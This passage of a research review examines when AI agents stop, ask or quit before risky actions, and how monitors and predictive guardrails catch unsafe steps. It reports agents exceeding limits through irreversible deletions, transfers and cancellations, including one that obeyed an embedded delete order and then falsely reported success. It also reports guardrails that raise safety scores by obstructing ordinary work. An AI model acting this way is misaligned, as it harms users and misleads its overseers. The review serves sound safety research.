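Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 125 people on scenes like the one in the bar. Uncertainty about the customer's wishes made people more likely to ask when the full list was long but had no clear effect when it was short, as the model predicts. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 21 points out of 100 when mistakes were serious and 19 when they were minor, so the predicted interaction between uncertainty and the seriousness of mistakes barely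 appeared. The account is therefore better supported as a rule for what an agent should do than as a description of what people do.

### The model's own confidence

To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested such estimates in a puzzle. A human sees a target pattern of four blocks and describes the blocks one at a time. The AI can't see the target and has to pick each block from 24 similar-looking pieces.

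They first compared two measures of GPT-4.1's confidence. One was the probability it assigned to the chosen piece's number while writing its move. This averaged 97 per cent, although only 53 per cent of the moves were right. When they prompted it separately for the probability of every piece, its average confidence in the chosen one was a more realistic 55 per cent. Even so, when one correct and one wrong move were picked at random, the correct move had the higher stated confidence only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

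Later tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities the models stated. As instructions went from very precise to vague, entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, roughly equivalent to going from four equally likely pieces to sixteen, and errors rose from 0 to 77 per cent. Adding pieces that resembled the right one raised errors from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed entropy. The model often became confident in a wrong piece instead of spreading its confidence over the similar ones, so an agent that stops or asks only when entropy is high would miss many of these mistakes.

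The models held back more often when they were less certain, but they rarely asked for clarification. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked after 3.5 per cent of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 after 16.7 per cent. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if the models expressed doubt whenever their entropy was above its median, they would flag 57 to 68 per cent of wrong moves and 41 to 48 per cent of right ones. Flagging half of all moves at random would flag about 50 per cent of each, so high entropy is a real but weak sign of a wrong move.

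A warning also has to help the person who receives it. In another experiment, 210 people judged recorded moves by GPT-4.1, about 36 per cent of which were correct. Each person saw one kind of message.

| Message from the AI | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
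| With the description, and doubt expressed when entropy was high | 50% | 60% |

The third message requires someone who already knows the answer. An agent could use the fourth, but people who saw it were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone. With the description, people accepted fewer wrong moves and did not reject more correct ones. A request for confirmation should therefore give the full address the contract will go to, instead of just asking whether to proceed.

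### Permission to quit

A designer can also tell the agent in words when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, testing 12 models on 144 tasks whose instructions left out something important. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that allowed the agent to quit and one that required it to quit under certain conditions.

In one task, the user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent sends everything to the first address. With permission to quit, it notices the ambiguity and sends the money anyway. With the explicit rules, it stops and asks, because the transfer is irreversible.

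Those rules require the agent to quit if every available action might cause harm, or if it needs more information to act safely. It must not quit if another action is definitely safe, or if it can safely find out more first. Like the Golden Handcuffs trigger, the first condition depends on whether any acceptable course of action remains.

Permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The explicit rules raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Among the six proprietary models, which quit most often, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The table shows five of the 12 models. The last column gives the calculated safety score each model would get with the ordinary prompt if it abandoned the same share of tasks at random before doing anything, assuming an untouched task scores 3.

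| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, explicit rules | Tasks quit | Safety with random quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% | 2.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 19% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% | 0.45 |

Of these five, only GPT-5 scored higher than random quitting would. The others may have quit after already doing something risky. Random quitting might reduce helpfulness more than the agents' own quitting did, but the calculation doesn't cover that. Every task contained a danger, so the study can't show how often the agents would abandon a harmless one. The scores are good evidence that clear instructions make agents stop more often, but weak evidence that the agents stop at the right moments.

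In other tests, agents acted without asking or mentioned the problem only after acting. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction to archive one file ended with an order to delete everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one record. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63 per cent of the runs where it made an irreversible cancellation, but only after cancelling.

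A user can also accidentally cause an agent to stop asking before it acts. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks for confirmation before deleting a to-do list, and the user tells the agent to just handle it. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers it to act without asking for confirmation, which could also apply to far more serious deletions.

### How often agents in use stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a sample of 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

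New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. So experienced users were replacing advance approval with watching and stepping in, which works only for mistakes they can still reverse.

The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its pauses and asked for approval before acting in 11 per cent. Most of the pauses had little to do with danger. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

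Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent first gets an explanation and can look for a safer way to continue. Neither company reports how many mistakes the pauses prevented.

### Checking only before irreversible steps

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, asking before every irreversible action, without a monitor, would interrupt a job of 100 actions less than once on average. A monitor that checks every action and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the safe ones would cause about five needless interruptions in the same job. The 0.8 per cent is only a rough guide, because Claude classified the actions and could not always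 tell real ones from simulated ones.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a check of this kind on agents that users had falsely accused of making mistakes. Such agents may "correct" work that was already right. The check blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced the rate of damaging corrections from 41.9 to 11.9 per cent. Turning it on only when the conversation showed signs of trouble gave a similar rate, 10.8 per cent. The agents still often admitted to mistakes they had not made.

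*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes checks that don't need a person. They work out an action's correct effect before it runs and block the action if that effect is uncertain. One version reached 95.8 per cent recall with 7 per cent false positives. For code edits, a method that first confirmed the edit's location silently misapplied only one edit in 8,320 trials.

Checking only irreversible steps is too narrow when other steps also carry high expected regret. A wrong assumption about what the user wants may be reversible and still waste a day's work, so an early question can be worthwhile. The check also fails if nobody recognises that a command is irreversible. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The change looks like a routine upgrade, but it breaks other services and may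 force the user to reinstall the system.

An agent can sometimes review what it has already done instead of predicting where its plan will lead. For example, emailing a summary is routine unless the agent has put confidential records in it. A check just before it sends the email can examine what it has read and written, so the agent doesn't have to foresee the leak several steps earlier. It needs a forecast mainly for steps like the Python upgrade, whose harm isn't visible when it acts.

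### Predicting an action's consequences

Several 2026 systems make such forecasts. Their papers compare them with "reactive" guardrails, which check whether the proposed action looks safe now. In this report, a reactive trigger responds to unfamiliarity, not apparent danger. None of these comparisons tests forecasting against a trigger based on unfamiliarity.

Chen and colleagues have a language model predict an action's immediate and later effects and list any safety rules it would break. If the risk is too high, the agent revises its action or plan. On tasks with delayed risks, agents using this method followed the rules in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 93.2 per cent for agents using HarmonyGuard, which checks the present step. The percentages imply 44 tasks, so the difference is only three. When the two methods were used to label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, Chen and colleagues'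 method was 90.6 per cent accurate and HarmonyGuard was 89.5 per cent accurate.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) sorts an agent's situation into five risk levels according to the data the agent has accessed, the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It estimates from 285 training runs how often agents move between levels, and uses those rates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. On 72 new runs, a monitor based on these estimates caught 94.7 per cent of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 per cent and raised false alarms on 38.2 per cent.

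Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Across the 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and 80 per cent of data-handling tasks, but in only 3 to 4 per cent of programming and system administration tasks. An alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run would have caught 97 per cent of the violations (180 of 186) and stopped 12 per cent of the safe runs (20 of 171), almost the same rates as the monitor's. The labels also can't show whether an agent removed private details before sending an email.

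*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of prediction. It uses a small neural network to predict a compressed version of the next state and estimate the risk from it. On one set of security tasks, it detected 77.2 per cent of unsafe runs, with false alarms on 9.8 per cent of safe ones. Removing the prediction step barely changed detection, at 76.1 per cent, but raised false alarms to 25.4 per cent. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, however, a check on the present step detected almost the same share of unsafe runs as DreamGuard with fewer false alarms, 19.6 per cent compared with 29.4.

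Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents with no external forecast, with an optional forecast, and with a forecast that could block actions. In digital office tasks, blocking raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100 but used about six times as much text processing. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for one model and fell for the other three. Longer-range forecasts also tended to miss more risks.

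The researchers then replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts' content, safety reached 90.1, but completion dropped to 13.7. A guardrail can therefore score well on safety by obstructing the agent, even if its predictions are poor.

They also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment to see its actual immediate effect. This gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. More accurate one-step predictions alone may therefore add little if the harm comes from later decisions.

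### Real and simulated losses

None of these studies measures real irreversible losses that a pause prevented. They differ in how close they come.

| What happened when an agent or person made a mistake | Studies |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because people judged imagined scenes or recorded moves | Tsvilodub and colleagues; Poelitz and colleagues |
| A language model or simulator supplied the consequences | Bonagiri and colleagues; Dhodapkar and Pishori |
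| The agent failed in a benchmark environment or a recorded run | Chen and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| The action could have real effects, but the study didn't track losses | Anthropic; Cursor |

Researchers could identify false alarms by letting the stopped agent continue in a copy of its software environment, much as *RESCUE* restarts simulated robots from saved states. Zhao and colleagues ran single actions this way. Running whole jobs the same way would allow a fair comparison between asking at every uncertain step, asking only before irreversible steps, and asking when a forecast predicts harm.
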